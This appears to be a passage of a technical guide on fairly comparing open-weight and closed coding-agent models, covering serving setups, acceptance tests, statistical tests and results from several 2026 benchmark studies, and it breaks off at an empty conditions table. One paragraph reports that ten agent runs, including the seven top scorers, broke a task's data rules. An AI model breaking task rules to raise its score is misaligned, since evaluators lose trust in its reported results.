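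Open-weight developers usually publish their weights, so a tester can still run the September version of V4.1-Flash. When a closed developer retires a version, outsiders can no longer run it. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the exact model name, the date, every setting and any version fingerprint the service returns, and treating the service's scores as specific to that date.

A closed service may run a safety filter outside the model, and the filter could block legitimate work on a security tool. DeepSeek offers an optional filter of this kind too. A self-hosted open-weight model has no external filter unless the user adds one, though the model itself may still refuse. In a product comparison, either kind of refusal should count as a failure, because the customer gets no patch. In a model comparison, the tester should also report scores that exclude tasks where an external filter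 blocked either model.

A compatibility layer between one company's harness and another's model can change settings as well as message formats. HY4-Preview's service turns thinking on when a request doesn't mention it, so Liu and Han's layer set the option explicitly to match the defaults of Anthropic's interface. In a separate test, turning thinking off reduced the model's passes on the hard tasks from 23 to 18. That drop could be chance, but a layer that changed the option by accident might well make the model fail a few more tasks.

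Liu and Han also checked the layer indirectly. Claude Opus 5.5 needs no layer in Claude Code, so if the layer had been holding other models back, Opus should have gained more from Claude Code than they did. Opus gained little or nothing, so a large general penalty is unlikely, but this check could miss a fault that affects only one model.

### Where to run the open model

| Option | Main advantage | Main risk |
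|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | The developer chose the template, parser and defaults | The model behind the name can change |
| A third-party host | Often cheaper or faster | Undisclosed precision and settings |
| Self-hosting at a stated precision | Fixed weights, and full control of the software | Setup mistakes and hardware costs |

The fairest way to serve an open-weight model in a comparison with a closed one is through its developer's own API. Both models then run as their developers intended, including any helpful processing outside the weights, such as Moonshot's restrictions on tool calls. A developer can change the model behind an API name, so the tester should finish all the runs before that happens, and discard or rerun trials if the model changes first.

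Self-hosting at the released precision is better when others need to repeat the study or readers plan to run the model themselves. It can be expensive, since vLLM's guide lists a minimum of 614 GB of graphics memory for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Settings also need converting, because "high" effort means 75 out of 100 on DeepSeek's service but 50 on a vLLM server.

A third-party host is a good choice when the tester wants to know whether that host's product is worth buying. Otherwise, it adds differences the tester may not be able to see. A routing service adds more, because it can send requests for one model to several hosts. Higton, Tucker and Barrie found in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* that setting the temperature to zero, which normally makes output more repeatable, wasn't enough to make results reproducible through OpenRouter. A tester who uses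 a router should set it to use one host and turn off automatic switching.

### A short acceptance test

Before any comparison, the tester should check the chosen endpoint against the developer's own service or published reference results:

1. Record the weights, precision, software version and launch options. For an API, record the host, model name and date. Set the temperature, top-p, repetition penalty and reply limit explicitly.
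2. On a self-hosted server, build the prompt for a short conversation that includes an earlier tool call and an empty message. Compare its tokens with those from the developer's reference software.
3. Send several hundred tool-calling requests to both endpoints. Compare how often the model calls a tool and how many calls are valid, and count rejected requests separately. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* does this for Kimi K2 by replaying Moonshot's prompts.
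4. Run a set of problems that need long answers, several times each. A lower average may reveal coarse rounding, and replies that stop at the limit reveal a cap that is too low.
5. Ask for a detail from the beginning of a conversation as long as the agent's will be. In the logs, check that the harness returns earlier reasoning if the model needs it.
6. Run about 20 practice coding tasks through the full harness, and read every trial that ends without a patch.

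The tester should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. Running the developer's endpoint twice shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. The tester should also repeat steps 3 and 4 at the end of the study, since a host can change its software or weights during the trials.

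## Telling a real gap from chance

Two runs of the same agent rarely produce the same score, even if the tester changes nothing between them. Before attributing a gap in scores to the models, a tester needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### Why identical runs differ

A model normally chooses each token partly at random. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable token, but tiny rounding differences on the server can still change which token that is when two are nearly tied. Once one token differs, every token after it can differ too.

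*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, at a task that involved adding a method to Django, a Python web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, and then the wording differed slightly. In one attempt, the model then searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

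Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times per combination, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and a temperature of zero didn't make the scores steadier. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent differ by about 1.7 points on average, and by more than 4 points about one time in twenty.

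These models passed at most 64% of the tasks on average. An agent that passes nearly everything has less room to vary.

### Comparing agents task by task

An agent's overall score can stay steady even when the tasks it solves vary a lot from run to run. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of one agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. Overall scores omit which tasks each agent solved, so comparing two agents task by task uses more information.

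Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 500 tasks once:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 320 | 42 |
| A fails | 28 | 110 |

A scores 72.4% and B scores 69.6%, a gap of 2.8 points. Their outcomes differ on 42 + 28 = 70 tasks, so the flip rate is 70/500, or 14%. The other 430 tasks provide no evidence about which agent is better.

McNemar's test uses only the 70 tasks on which the agents disagreed. If the agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour A as B. The p-value is the probability that equally good agents would split the 70 tasks at least as unevenly as 42 to 28, in either direction. Here it is about 0.12, or 12%. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which with 70 disagreements requires a split of at least 44 to 26, or a lead of 3.6 percentage points.

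The same 2.8-point lead would be much stronger evidence if the agents had disagreed on only 30 tasks, split 22 to 8, which would give a p-value of about 0.016. Readers can't tell which case applies from two overall scores, so testers should publish the result for every task.

Comparing task by task also makes the estimate more precise, because a hard task tends to lower both agents' scores. The standard error of the gap between A and B, meaning its typical random error, is 1.7 points when both attempt the same 500 tasks. It would be 2.9 points if they had attempted separate sets of 500. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends task-by-task comparison for language models in general.

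McNemar's test treats tasks as independent, but bugs from the same project can have a lot in common. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) checked for this by averaging the differences within each project and then testing whether the projects agreed.

Repeated trials need similar care, because five trials on each of 100 tasks are not equivalent to 500 tasks. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) acknowledges that its McNemar test does not account for this, and reports how many tasks gained and lost. It is better to average each agent's results on each task and then compare the averages. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) does this with three runs, using a test that accepts values between pass and fail.

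### Measured flip rates

Liu and Han measured how often outcomes flipped on their 45 hard tasks:

| What changed between the runs | Pairs of runs | Median flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 22 | 13.3% |
| The harness | 21 | 13.3% |
| The model | 70 | 25.6% |

The rerun flip rate is the baseline for the others. If two agents have probabilities p and q of solving a task, their flip rate exceeds the average of their rerun flip rates by the average of (p − q)² across tasks. In Liu and Han's results, changing the harness adds nothing to the baseline, while changing the model adds about 12 percentage points, which corresponds to a typical difference of 35 points in the chance of solving a given task. This is a rough estimate because the medians come from different sets of agents.

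A high flip rate doesn't mean that one agent is better. Two agents can solve quite different tasks and still get the same score.

### How large a gap a test can find

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real gap of a given size. Tests on small task sets have little power. With a flip rate of 14%, two runs on 45 tasks disagree on about six tasks. All six must favour the same agent for the result to be significant, because even five to nothing gives p = 0.06. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks detects a true 13-point difference only about half the time. With about 445 tasks, a test detects a 5-point difference four times in five.

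Low power also exaggerates the gaps that do reach significance. On 45 tasks, a lead has to be at least six tasks, or 13 points, to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, every significant lead will be more than twice that.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers, from data noise, which comes from the particular tasks in the benchmark. Averaging over more runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. If A happens to suit the 500 chosen tasks unusually well, more runs won't remove that advantage.

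For A and B, suppose that 10% of tasks flip when either agent is rerun. That leaves 4 percentage points of their 14% flip rate for lasting differences between them. With K runs of each agent on 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap is roughly √((0.04 + 0.10/K)/500):

| Runs of each agent | Standard error | Lead needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
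| 10 | 1.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |

The first row gives 3.3 points where McNemar's test required 3.6, because this formula is an approximation. Running each agent three times helps a lot, but after that, adding tasks usually helps more than adding runs. Someone who cares only about these 500 tasks can drop the 0.04, in which case extra runs keep helping.

Wang uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model from different points in its training. Treating their results as unrelated revealed no meaningful difference. Pairing the results by task gave a lead of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five successive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

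For a fixed set of tasks, each agent needs about 16 × (standard deviation between runs)² / (gap)² runs for 80% power. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, finding a 2-point gap takes nine runs per agent and finding a 1-point gap takes 36.

A single task can require even more. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) made 584 runs of agents that improve a program for predicting flight delays. The score was the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Six pairings of model and harness ran 52 times each. Their average scores differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same pairing. With three runs each, the weaker of two pairings that shared a model came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

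Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that detecting this improvement takes about 21 runs of each model. Telling the best of three harnesses from the worst takes 39 runs of each harness with the larger model and 113 with the smaller one.

These numbers don't transfer to a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, where much of the luck averages out. The study also shows that a gap measured precisely through many runs can still shrink on new data. Hundreds of runs had put the larger model's advantage at 0.0091 on one year of flights, but when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same finished programs on flights from the following year, it fell to 0.0027.

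### Showing that two agents are about equal

A p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that A and B are equally good. To show that, the tester needs an equivalence bound, the largest gap that wouldn't matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the bound, the tester can rule out a larger gap.

The interval for A's lead over B runs from about 0 to 5.5 points, so with an equivalence bound of 5 points, the comparison shows neither that A is better nor that the agents are equivalent. At the same flip rate, a tester needs about 480 tasks, with one run each, for an 80% chance of confirming that two equally good agents are within 5 points of each other. Confirming that they are within 2 points takes about 3,000 tasks.

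The tester should choose the bound before seeing results, based on what would change a decision. Liu and Han began with 10 points and tightened it to 5 after running their larger task set. Tightening a bound is less worrying than loosening it, because a tighter bound is harder to meet, but choosing it in advance would have been more convincing.

The analysis also needs testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be a false alarm. It also cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Coding-agent testers can run the same check on pairs of reruns of the same agent. If far more than 5% of the pairs differ significantly, the error bars are too narrow.

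### Making many comparisons

Among 20 comparisons of equally good agents, one will on average be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 435 pairs, 194 differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and 41 afterwards. None of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries differed significantly even before correction, so a one-place difference in rank on that leaderboard isn't evidence of a real gap. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and entries with more varied scores, 14 of 23 adjacent pairs differed significantly. *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in another comparison weren't significant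 after correction.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can also change the conclusion of a small study. In Dan and colleagues' harness study, Kimi K3 solved 17 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and 6 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode (p = 0.03). But the study made nine harness comparisons, and this difference isn't significant after Holm's correction.

A difference that is significant after correction can still be due to chance. In one of Liu and Han's runs on the larger task set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, with a corrected p of 0.024. Over two runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

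A tester who tries five open-weight models and then compares the best with a closed model needs to correct for choosing that model after seeing the scores, as does a tester who picks the best effort setting afterward. Naming one open-weight and one closed model in advance avoids the need for this correction.

### When the leader depends on the harness

Two of Liu and Han's models swap places when the harness changes. The table gives the average number of hard tasks passed, out of 45, over two runs:

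| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| HY4-Preview | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.5 | 27.0 |
| HY4-Preview's lead | +4.5 | −4.5 |

Averaged over both harnesses, the models tie at 23.75. The interaction is the difference between the two leads, 4.5 − (−4.5) = 9 tasks, or 20 points. With a rerun flip rate of 13%, chance would typically move this figure by about 2.4 tasks, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. However, Liu and Han's results contain 63 such two-by-two tables, and this one appears here because the leader changes, so the true interaction is probably smaller.

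Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the larger GLM model improved the score in both agents, by 0.0152 in Pi and by 0.0055 in OpenCode. The difference between these gains remained significant after correction, but they hadn't planned that comparison, and the difference was no longer significant on the later year's flights.

Interactions between models and harnesses limit what a large benchmark can establish about the models. A harness that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the gaps between them. If it helps one model more than another, adding tasks or reruns in that harness only measures the combined effect more precisely. Testing in more harnesses helps separate the model's effect from the harness's. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliably nine agent benchmarks, most with two or three harnesses, rank their models.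 Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What variance shares mean

Dan and colleagues divided the variation among the 5,778 pass-or-fail results in their harness study into five parts:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Harness | 0.29% |
| Interaction between model and harness | 0.36% |
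| Remainder | 65.0% |

A model share of 2.65% is compatible with a large gap in pass rates. Suppose one agent passes 90% of tasks and another passes 80%. Their average is 85%, so the variance of a single result is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Each agent is 5 points from the average, so the gap between them contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, or about 2% of that variance. The share is small because individual passes and failures vary so much. In Dan and colleagues' study, the models' averages across harnesses range from 88.5% for Inkling to 97.1% for Kimi K3.

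Because Dan and colleagues counted one attempt per task for each combination, the remainder includes both luck and any lasting strengths that particular agents have on particular tasks.

The study covers only three open-weight models, so its shares don't directly measure the gap between open and closed models. They also depend heavily on Inkling. Without it, the other two models' averages are less than 1 point apart, and the model share would be far smaller.

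Other studies report much larger shares because they divide up a different total. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) divides only the variation in agents' estimated ability, which excludes differences between tasks and the luck of single trials. Among SWE-bench Verified entries whose models and harnesses appear in several combinations, it attributes 81% of this variation to the model, 14% to the harness and 5% to the particular pairing. Counting only the model, harness and interaction terms in Dan and colleagues' table gives roughly similar shares of 80%, 9% and 11%.

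Bulut's estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 54 to 93% for the model's share. The gap in points and its confidence interval are more useful than any of these shares for deciding whether one agent is better than another.

### Trials that crash

A trial can end without a normal result because the agent failed or because the testing system did. Liu and Han exclude trials lost to infrastructure faults from the total, but they score trials that reach a step, time, context or output limit as usual. This is sensible because a customer would also experience the agent's failures. In their first runs on the larger task set, at most 3 of 447 trials per agent were lost, so the missing results could change an agent's score by less than 1 point.

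*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) follows a stricter rule, keeping a task only if all six conditions produced a valid result with no error, timeout or budget overrun. This gives every condition the same tasks, but it can hide real failures. Suppose agent A passes 60 of 100 tasks and times out on 20, while agent B never times out and passes 65, including 5 of those 20. Dropping the 20 tasks erases B's 5-point lead, because both agents then have 60 passes out of 80.

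The tester should decide what counts as an infrastructure fault before looking at the scores, and rerun every affected trial under the original conditions. Running out of memory normally counts as the agent's failure if all agents have the same limit.

Damaged records can distort an analysis more than missing ones. Bulut found a Gemini 3 Pro entry with a reported score of 69.6% whose task file marked every task as failed. Including this entry and one other damaged file would have increased his estimate of variation between pairings more than fivefold. Checking the total of the task results against the reported score would catch this kind of error.

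Trials that break the rules also need to be counted separately. Ten of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's 312 main runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules. Excluding them barely changed the spread between the pairings' averages, but it lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770.

### Reruns under unequal conditions

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct for unequal conditions. If differences in effort and time limits account for 5 points of a 6-point lead, a hundred reruns will still show the 6-point lead, with a tiny p-value. More runs can also confirm a false tie. In the data-extraction benchmark that Zhang and colleagues audited, the harness did so much of the work that two unrelated models received the same scores on every version of a task, and more runs in that harness wouldn't have separated them.

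Unequal conditions can also arise during a study, for example when a provider updates a model or its servers become busy. Alternating the two agents' trials exposes both to most such changes. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran their two GLM models on consecutive days, so a change in the service could have contributed to the 0.0091 gain they found. This is less likely because their smaller, earlier study ran both models on the same day and found a similar gain of 0.0075.

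## The gap that remains under matched conditions

When testers keep most conditions nearly equal, the best closed models still tend to solve more hard coding tasks than the best open-weight ones. The lead shrinks to a few tasks, or disappears, on tasks that nearly every strong model can solve and in sessions where a user reports failures. No study matches every condition, and several of the largest gaps come from comparing one developer's best model with another's cheap one.

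### A strong closed model against cheaper open ones

Liu and Han gave all seven models the same harnesses, tasks, network rules and step cap. The Claude and DeepSeek models generally had the same 46-minute time limit. Reasoning effort was less equal, since Claude Opus 5.5 ran at high effort and the DeepSeek models ran at their defaults.

Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks, and the best of the other six models passed 27. Within any one harness, Opus led the best open-weight model by 11 to 15 tasks, or 24 to 33 points. (This leaves out HY4-Preview, which can't safely count as open-weight without confirmation that Tencent has published its weights. Including it would cut the largest lead to 12 tasks.)

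Chance is unlikely to explain the lead. The closest comparison is in OpenCode, where Opus failed 7 tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed 18. Even if the two models failed entirely different tasks, which would make the evidence weakest, the p-value would be 0.04.

But the other six models are mostly small or low-cost. The study didn't include Kimi K3 or the full-size GLM-5.3, so it can't show how far the best open-weight models trail Opus.

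### Choosing the pair

A tester could match an open and a closed model on size, price or release date, or compare the best available model of each kind. Matching on size is rarely practical because developers of closed models usually don't publish it.

Price is a sensible basis for comparing models when someone has a fixed budget. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 models 17 programming tasks about how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. Each model tried every task five times, answering in a single reply at high effort without running any code. The closed GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 54.1% of trials and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.9%. The two are only roughly matched on price, since Luna cost 1.6 times as much as V4 Flash for input and 4.7 times as much for output. They are still much closer than V4 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, which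 cost about 80 times as much for input and 200 times as much for output.

The best available model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 87.1% of trials. The next three models were also closed, and the lowest of them scored 80.0%, so the best open-weight model trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by at least 7 points.

Hamdi and colleagues also ran six of the models as agents in two harnesses, with the same limits of 2 million tokens, 200 iterations and two hours. V4 Flash's success rate rose to 65.9% in a minimal harness called SimpleAgent but only to 44.7% in OpenHands. The limits also affected some models more than others. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five single-reply trials but ran out of tokens in all five OpenHands trials of the same task.

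Comparing models released around the same time shows how far one side trails the other at that point. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models released or updated between July and September 2026. All 2,196 runs used the same version of Claude Code, a context window of 200,000 tokens and, where the model supported it, high reasoning effort. None of the models came from Anthropic, so none ran in its own developer's harness. The models still ran on different services with their own sampling defaults, and "high" may have meant different amounts of reasoning for different models.

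Each of the 61 tasks develops one feature through two to eight stages. In one task, a user of the drawing program Excalidraw first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connectors to reroute when someone drags a shape. Feng and colleagues tried three ways of giving the work to an agent:

- It received the full specification at the start and worked in one session.
- It received the requests in stages, with no reports of failures.
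- It received the requests in stages, and after a failed check it got a report of up to two problems. It could make at most two revisions per stage.

To succeed, the final program had to meet every requirement without breaking what already worked. The table gives the number of tasks completed, with the closed model first:

| Pair, with release dates | Full specification | Staged requests | Staged, with correction |
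|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 9), Kimi K3 (July 19) | 32, 24 | 38, 33 | 43, 43 |
| Grok 4.6 (August 12), GLM-5.3 (August 19) | 17, 27 | 23, 31 | 39, 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 3), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 10) | 36, 26 | 42, 35 | 44, 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra, best open-weight model in each column | 36, 27 | 42, 35 | 44, 43 |

With the full specification, the gap between a closed and an open-weight model depends on the pair, ranging from a 10-task lead for the closed model to a 10-task lead for the open-weight one. Grok 4.6 is closed, yet only one of the 12 models completed fewer tasks in that scenario. A general claim about closed models would therefore be misleading.

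Astra's nine-task lead over GLM-5.3 is borderline statistically significant. If Astra solved 12 tasks that GLM failed and GLM solved 3 that Astra failed, the p-value is 0.035. If the split was 14 to 5, it is 0.06. Choosing the best open-weight model after seeing the scores narrows the measured gap slightly.

Someone choosing between two particular models needs a comparison of those two. The best available model on each side is the most informative choice for judging whether open-weight models have caught up, provided the tester names both in advance. The release dates should appear next to the scores, since a newer model may lead simply because it is newer.

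### When a user reports failures

Astra's lead over the best open-weight model falls from nine tasks to one once the agents receive failure reports. Fixing reported failures seems to make up for some weakness in getting a feature right the first time. Kimi K3 completed eight tasks after receiving at least one report, and Astra completed six.

But some of the narrowing is probably luck, because Feng and colleagues ran each model only once per task in each scenario. Kimi K3 completed 35 tasks in the third scenario without receiving a failure report, already more than the 33 it completed in the second, where no reports were available. Across all 12 models, 119 failures in the second scenario became successes in the third. In 57 of these cases, the agent received no failure report in the successful run, so it can't have succeeded by correcting a reported failure.

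The open and closed models also didn't form separate groups in how well they kept earlier work intact. When Feng and colleagues rechecked passed requirements at later stages, Astra had kept all 57 working and V4.1-Flash had kept 61 of 62, while GPT-5.6 Sol had kept 47 of 55 and Grok 4.6 had kept 33 of 46.

### SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues used the same tasks, 50-minute limit, network rules and grading for every system in their main comparison, but the harness and effort setting varied. The hard split is a subset of 51 tasks.

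| Model and effort | Weights | Harness | All 642 tasks | Hard split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (xhigh) | Closed | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (high) | Closed | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 (max) | Open | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Closed | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | Open | mini-SWE-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | Closed | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
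| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | Closed | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (xhigh) | Closed | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (xhigh) | Closed | Codex | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling (xhigh) | Open | mini-SWE-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (high) | Closed | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Kimi K3 and Astra are effectively tied. Kimi leads by four tasks on the full set, and Astra leads by one on the hard split.

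Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by 1.9 points overall and by 9.8 points on the hard split, but the overall gap is better established. On the full set, Opus failed 4 tasks and Kimi failed 16, which gives a p-value of about 0.01 even if they had no failures in common. On the hard split, Opus failed 1 and Kimi failed 6. Even if Kimi also failed the task that Opus failed, leaving 5 tasks that only Kimi failed, the difference wouldn't be significant.

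Opus 5's 1.9-point lead could still come from the harness or the effort setting. If Opus 5 does about 2 points better in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, as Opus 5.5 did on Liu and Han's larger task set, the harness would account for the whole lead.

Among the five systems that share the mini-SWE-agent harness, the open-weight models do best. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both beat Gemini 3.8 Flash and Haiku 5.5. However, this comparison pairs the strongest open-weight models with smaller closed ones, the reverse of the pairing problem in Liu and Han's study. The time limit may also have lowered Gemini's score. Gemini ran out of time on 13 of the tasks it failed, and it trails Kimi K3 by 15 tasks on the hard split.

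### How a high score hides a gap

Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by only 2 points on the full benchmark but by 31 points on the hard split. The hard tasks make up only 8% of the benchmark, so Astra's lead of 16 tasks there adds 2.5 points to its overall lead. The two models score about the same on the other 591 tasks, where Gemini's slight advantage reduces Astra's overall lead by half a point. The small overall gap is a ceiling effect, since two models that pass nearly every task can't differ much in their average scores.

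A hard subset can reveal the difference, but the way testers choose it can affect the scores. Dan and colleagues began with tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, and each family's failures made the tasks it found difficult more likely to be included. Scores on the subset may therefore be lower, and some gaps wider, than on new tasks of equal difficulty. Liu and Han avoided this by using human estimates of how long each task would take.

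Even with well-chosen hard tasks, a wider gap in points doesn't prove that the stronger model's advantage grows with difficulty. Liu and Han's results in Claude Code illustrate the problem:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Lead | Passes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger set | 94.4% | 83.4% | 11.1 points | 16.9 and 5.0 |
| 45 hard tasks | 80.7% | 52.2% | 28.5 points | 4.2 and 1.1 |

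Opus's lead in percentage points is more than twice as large on the hard tasks as on the larger set, but its advantage in passes per failure is about the same, at 3.4 times on the larger set and 3.8 times on the hard one. Most of the increase in points is to be expected because scores on the hard tasks are further from 100%, which leaves more room for a gap. This may also explain why the closed models have a larger lead on NIBench without a written protocol.

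The lead in points shows a customer how many more tasks one model will complete, while passes per failure is better for comparing a lead on easy tasks with a lead on hard ones.

### A 36-point gap under unequal settings

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, tested what happens when the code, tools or requirements change while an agent is working. They saved the agent's state partway through a task and continued from it twice, once with the change and once without. Every agent had the same tasks and available tools, and could use 1 million tokens after that point.

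The other conditions favoured the closed models, which ran in their developers' own applications at xhigh effort. Huang and colleagues served the open-weight models themselves at temperature zero, with at most 4,096 tokens per reply. Moonshot's own service runs Kimi at temperature 1.0, and a reasoning model can easily use up 4,096 tokens before it calls a tool.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | Lead |
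|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 67.35% | 31.41% | 35.9 points |
| Change during the work | 24.79% | 12.09% | 12.7 points |

Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model in this test. Astra led it by 36 points, compared with 20 points in Feng and colleagues' shared harness with the full specification. The benchmarks differ, so the reply limit and temperature may not be the only causes of the larger lead, but the SWE-Shift figure is poor evidence for the size of the gap between the models. Huang and colleagues raised the total token budget for five systems and found little benefit beyond 4 million tokens, but that check doesn't show whether the limit on each reply affected the scores.

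The change made the tasks harder, but the gap in points shrank because of a floor effect, where low scores leave little room for a difference. Astra succeeded about twice as often as Kimi K3 both with and without the change. The closed models were not generally better at handling the change either. Astra retained 30% of its original successes after the change, compared with 31% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 35% for the older Kimi K2.6.

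There is little evidence that the gap grows with the length of the work. In SWE-Shift, Astra did 20 points worse when the change came late rather than early, while the Kimi and DeepSeek models did slightly better. Later changes leave less work to do and come after a longer conversation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

### An open-weight model ahead of Sonnet

The closed model doesn't always win in a shared harness. Wiedmann and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 5 with the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B on their astronomy and genomics tasks, giving both agents the same tools, instructions and time limits. Qwen ran at 8-bit precision because of limited hardware, which should if anything have hurt its score.

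Sonnet made less than half as many tool calls as Qwen and about a fifth as many tool-call errors, but it had a lower average score and cost more at list prices. The time limits of 5 to 20 minutes may be part of the reason, since extra time affected Sonnet's results more than any other setting did. The scores also exclude unfinished runs, so they don't fully measure how often each agent would give a user a good result.

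In Agents' Last Exam, which Liu and Han cite, 16.8 points separate the best and worst of the twelve models tested in one harness. The paper doesn't give a figure for the gap between open and closed models, and most of the results come from single runs.

### Cost per solved task

An open-weight model that solves fewer tasks can still be the better buy. Dividing the average cost per trial by the pass rate gives the cost per solved task, including the money spent on failures. These figures come from Liu and Han's hard tasks, with yuan converted at 7 to the dollar:

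| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.53 | $0.47 | $0.46 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.61 | $0.34 | $0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.08 | $0.11 | $0.10 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs about a fifth as much as Opus per solved task at its predecessor's list prices, which Liu and Han assumed. GLM-5.3-Flash is cheaper than Opus in two harnesses and more expensive in Claude Code. HY4-Preview costs more than Opus in all three harnesses, at $0.58 to $0.94.

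These averages don't include the value of the extra tasks that Opus solves. A user can spend some of the savings on further attempts with the cheaper model, but this helps only if a test can identify the successful attempt and the model can solve the task at all.

A low price per token also doesn't reliably mean a low total cost. Dan and colleagues spent about $3 per task on Gemini 3.8 Flash and $2.30 on GPT-6 Astra, or $3.16 and $2.37 per solved task. A comparison that matches models on price should therefore match their cost per task, measured in a few practice runs.

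Which model is cheaper can depend on whether people provide a full specification or make staged requests and correct the work. In Feng and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 used 16.9 million tokens per completed task with the full specification, while Astra used 2.6 million. With staged requests and correction, the figures were 23.9 million and 12.3 million. Hamdi and colleagues list Astra's input and output prices at 3.7 times Kimi K3's. If both models had the same mix of input and output tokens and received no cache discounts, Kimi K3 would cost about 75% more than Astra per completed task with the full specification, but about half as much as Astra with staged requests and correction.

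## A complete protocol, worked through

Suppose a software team wants to know whether DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, could take over code repairs from Claude Opus 5.5, a closed one. The team picked both models before seeing any scores, and the result will apply only to this pair. Before doing anything else, the tester writes down the question:

> What share of tasks does each model solve when all models have the same tasks, harness and step limit, and no internet access? Does the answer depend on the harness or the limit?

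The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han could run and score about 490 of its 500 tasks offline. The tester draws 400 of these at random, keeping the original mix of easy and hard tasks, and saves the other 90 or so for practice. The benchmark isn't ideal, since strong models solve most of the tasks and either model's training data may have included some of the published fixes. But Liu and Han report what a trial costs with each model, so the cost of the study is easy to estimate.

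Both models run in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, which neither developer made. With two step limits and three runs of each combination, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 400 = 9,600 trials.

### The conditions

In this table, "equal" means equal for the two models. The harnesses can differ from each other because both models run in both.

| Condition | Value | Status | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
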